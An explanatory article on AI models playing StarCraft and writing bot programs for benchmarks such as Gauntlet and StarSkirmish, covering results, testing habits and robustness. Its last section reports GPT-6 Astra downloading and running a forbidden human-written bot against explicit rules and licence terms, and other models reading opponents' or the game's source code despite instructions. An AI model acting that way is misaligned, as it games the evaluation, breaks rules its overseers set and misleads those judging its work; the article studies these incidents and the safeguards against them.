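Newer models have played the original StarCraft live. Swerdlow ran 171 games between them, with each combination of model and reasoning effort playing 18. GPT-6 Astra won all 18 at its highest effort, Claude Fable won 15 and Claude Opus 5 won 12. But Swerdlow judged that none played above beginner level, and thought a beginner using a cannon rush would have won every game.

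One reason is that the game keeps running while the model thinks. Astra averaged 12.6 actions per minute at its highest effort, far fewer than a typical human player. In one game, Grok 4.6 issued only six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never produced a combat unit.

OpenAI's models exploited their opponents' slow decision-making, often by sending a Probe, a Protoss worker, across the map to attack enemy workers or buildings. A single Probe is a minor threat, but the opposing models often spent dozens of seconds deciding how to respond and did nothing else in the meantime. AlphaStar also overreacted to MaNa's raids, but it responded quickly.

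Astra won more games at higher effort settings, with 14 wins out of 18 at low, 16 at medium and all 18 at the highest. GPT-5.6 Sol won 12, 13 and 11 at the same settings. With only 18 games per setting, differences of one or two wins mean little.

*LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) measured more directly how thinking time affects play in League of Legends, another real-time game. Models attempted 36 short tasks using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. At low effort, Astra took an average of 7.5 seconds per response and completed 25% of the tasks. At high effort, it took 16.7 seconds and completed 16.7%. The longer delays also cut its average number of responses per task from 44 to 27. Two experienced human players tried the same tasks, and every task proved achievable.

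### Writing a program in advance

A program written before the game avoids this problem because it can react within a fraction of a second. *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) describes Gauntlet, an experiment that tests how well models can write such programs for StarCraft II, Civilization and several smaller games.

For StarCraft II, each model received a description of the game, access to the raw interface, an empty file and general programming tools, but no example program or framework for writing StarCraft bots. The researchers set a difficulty level but did not state a budget or deadline, so the model had to decide what to test and when to stop. In a single session, it could write a program, play practice games, study the results and revise the program any number of times.

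The program left in the file at the end then played 16 games at the same level without the language model, on maps and random seeds that the model hadn't seen. The next table uses the players' names for the levels.

| Model that wrote the program | Level | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 (Elite) | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 (Harder) | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6 (Very Hard) | 64% |
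| Claude Fable 5 | 7 (Elite) | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 10 (Cheater, Insane) | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 (Elite) | 92% (12, 16 and 16 of 16) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 (Cheater, Insane) | 69% (16, 5 and 12 of 16) |

Astra's results at level 10 are impressive, since that opponent cheats. The gap between 16 wins and 5 is too large to be luck in the exam games alone, so the quality of the program varied greatly between sessions. After only 12 minutes of one session, Astra had written a version that would have won all 16 games, but its final version won 12.

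The models did some debugging. In one session, a program won a practice game after 46,824 of the 48,000 steps allowed. The model added extra logging and replayed the scenario to find out why the game had taken so long. The program had no record of where the enemy's remaining buildings were, so its army was wandering. The model added a systematic search of the map by several squads, and the program won the retest in 67% fewer steps. The final version won 14 of its 16 exam games.

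### Programs that are only as good as they need to be

Huang and Xiao also tested some programs at levels other than the one they were written for. Astra's best level-10 program won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels. But none of its three level-7 programs won more than one of six games at level 10, although two of them had won every exam game at level 7.

The failures at level 10 don't necessarily mean that the programs had overfitted to level 7, because the level-10 opponent is also much stronger. But Astra could write a program that beat the level-10 opponent when given that task. A session aimed at level 7 gave the model no reason to keep improving its program once it was winning. The level-10 program is stronger, but its 59 wins came against ten versions of the same built-in AI, so they don't show that it can handle a wide range of strategies.

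The models also did little testing of their final programs. In its StarCraft II sessions, Fable 5 ran a median of two full-length tests of the exact final version on new scenarios. A program that wins 60% of its games will win two in a row 36% of the time, so two wins are weak evidence. A late change can also make a program much worse. In one of Fable 5's level-7 sessions, successive versions went from 12 exam wins to none before the final one won 13.

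Testing programs on new scenarios might help. In Gauntlet's roguelike, a small dungeon game, Huang and Xiao paused Fable 5's sessions and continued each with two copies of the model, one that kept testing its program on the same scenarios and one that received new ones. Nine of the twelve pairs finished, and in all nine the copy with new scenarios produced the better program, by an average of 12.4 percentage points. The same experiment with Opus 5 found no clear benefit, perhaps because most of its programs were already near the maximum score. Sonnet 5 didn't clearly benefit either, but it often made little use of the tests.

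### Why beating the built-in AI doesn't rule out weaknesses

A program's exploitability depends on the best response to it, and the built-in AI is only one fixed opponent. If a program wins all 16 games, the built-in AI's average payoff is −1. This proves only that the program's exploitability is at least −1, which we already knew because exploitability can't be negative. A program with a perfect score could therefore still have any level of exploitability, including the maximum.

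The cheating levels don't solve this problem, because extra resources give the script a larger army but don't make it look for the program's weaknesses.

The two TStarBots that Sun and colleagues built in 2018 had weaknesses that the built-in AI didn't expose. According to TNW, TStarBot2 beat the built-in AI more often than TStarBot1 did, but it lost every game against TStarBot1 because it couldn't defend against that bot's attack. TStarBot1 stopped winning against human players once they knew that it preferred to rush with Zerglings.

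Testing the Gauntlet programs for such weaknesses should be fairly easy. A finished program doesn't change, so researchers could train an opponent against it or ask a coding model to write one designed only to beat it. Huang and Xiao have released their collection of programs, so other researchers could try this.

An attacker who can read the code would have a further advantage. If a program always attacks when it has 40 soldiers, for example, an opponent can prepare for that moment. But the developer can read the code too, and may be able to fix a weakness by changing one rule instead of retraining a network.

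### Against bots written by people

StarSkirmish, a bot-writing benchmark by McPheeters, tests models' bots against opponents written by people, in Brood War rather than StarCraft II. Each model has one hour to write a Protoss bot in C++. The model starts with a skeleton bot that only mines, the source code of three demonstration bots, and two libraries that help with combat and map analysis. It can play practice games and read detailed reports of them.

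In the second edition, from October 2026, nine models wrote five bots each. Every bot played 18 games against each of 13 opponents: ten competitive bots written by people and the three demonstration bots. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol. But against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, Astra's bots won only 7% of their games, or about 19 of 270.

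Stardust and BananaBrain are difficult opponents. In a 2021 bot tournament, Stardust won 95.6% of its 1,350 games and BananaBrain won 79.7%, according to results from Memorial University. Their developers also had far more than an hour to work on them.

The 7% can't be compared directly with Astra's 69% against StarCraft II's hardest built-in AI, because the games, time limits and starting materials differ. The better opponents in StarSkirmish probably explain a good part of the gap. The one-hour limit may not be the main reason, since Astra's level-7 programs in Gauntlet were already winning an average of 14.3 of their 16 exam games within the first hour.

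The models' choice of practice opponents also seems to matter. The number of practice games against the seven strongest bots was the best predictor of a model's score. Astra, Sol and Gemini 4 Argon played these bots early, while still losing to them. Some of the weakest models rarely or never played them. This fits the idea that a program improves most against opponents that expose its faults, but better models may simply choose harder opponents and also write better bots. Claude Fable 5.1 practised almost entirely against weaker bots and still scored about as well as the models in third and fourth place.

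StarSkirmish is a limited test of robustness because the 13 bots that a model can practise against are the same 13 that determine its score, although the final games use new random seeds. A model could raise its score by writing a specific counter to each bot. In the first edition, the models' bots also played each other, so they faced some unfamiliar opponents. McPheeters dropped those games so that a model's score would no longer depend on which other models took part. All the games are also Protoss against Protoss on three two-player maps, and he notes that real tournaments are much harder.

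### How GPT-6 Astra copied a rival

In a longer contest called StarSkirmish Hillclimb, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had to improve their bots until the bots could beat five tiers of opponents, ending with Stardust and PurpleWave. Playtech's *GPT-6 Astra nu a reușit să bată oamenii la StarCraft* reports that this contest had no one-hour limit. Bauer's *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot* reports that the models could practise against established bots, but the rules explicitly forbade them to read those bots' source code.

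On 2 October 2026, after failing to beat a human-written bot called Pluto, Astra downloaded Stardust and began running it in place of its own bot. Any further wins would have been evidence of the programming skill of Stardust's author, Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen. The copying also conflicted with Stardust's licence, which forbids entering modified versions in StarCraft AI competitions without Nielsen's written permission. He added this condition because people had flooded tournaments in 2018 with slightly altered copies of his earlier bot, Locutus.

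McPheeters restored an earlier version of Astra's code, without the copied material, and let the model continue. A few hours later, he reported that its bot was beating top programs, according to Clubic's *GPT-6 Astra a tenté de tricher à StarCraft*. These wins are better evidence of Astra's own ability, but it is unclear whether McPheeters also reset the model's memory of the session. If he didn't, the model could still have used anything it had read in Stardust's code.

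McPheeters and several reports described Astra as frustrated. Playtech points out that there is no evidence for this. We know only that the model was losing and took a shortcut that the rules forbade.

The incident resembles reward hacking, since running Stardust would have produced wins without the programming the contest was meant to test. But Astra broke an explicit rule, so a badly specified goal doesn't fully explain what it did. The SMAC agents that let enemy shields recover were doing what their reward encouraged, and nobody had told them not to.

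The contest's safeguards were also inadequate. Stardust's code was public, and as Clubic notes, Astra must have had network access to download it. The ban therefore worked only if the model complied. A safer setup would have let the models play against Stardust without access to its code, and checked each new version of a bot for copied material before it played.

The risk was already known in February 2026, when the developer of LLM Skirmish, a similar contest, wrote on HN Showcase that probably a third of the project's code went into securing the environment, because GPT-5.2 kept trying to read its opponents' strategies in advance. Huang and Xiao found similar behavior in Gauntlet, where the model read the game's source code in 30 of 292 trials of the roguelike. It did so despite instructions discouraging it, but gained no measurable advantage in the exam.

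The second edition of StarSkirmish, published 13 days after the incident, gives the models no web tools or other internet access. This should prevent them from downloading a rival's code during the hour, but it can't show whether they would download it if they could.
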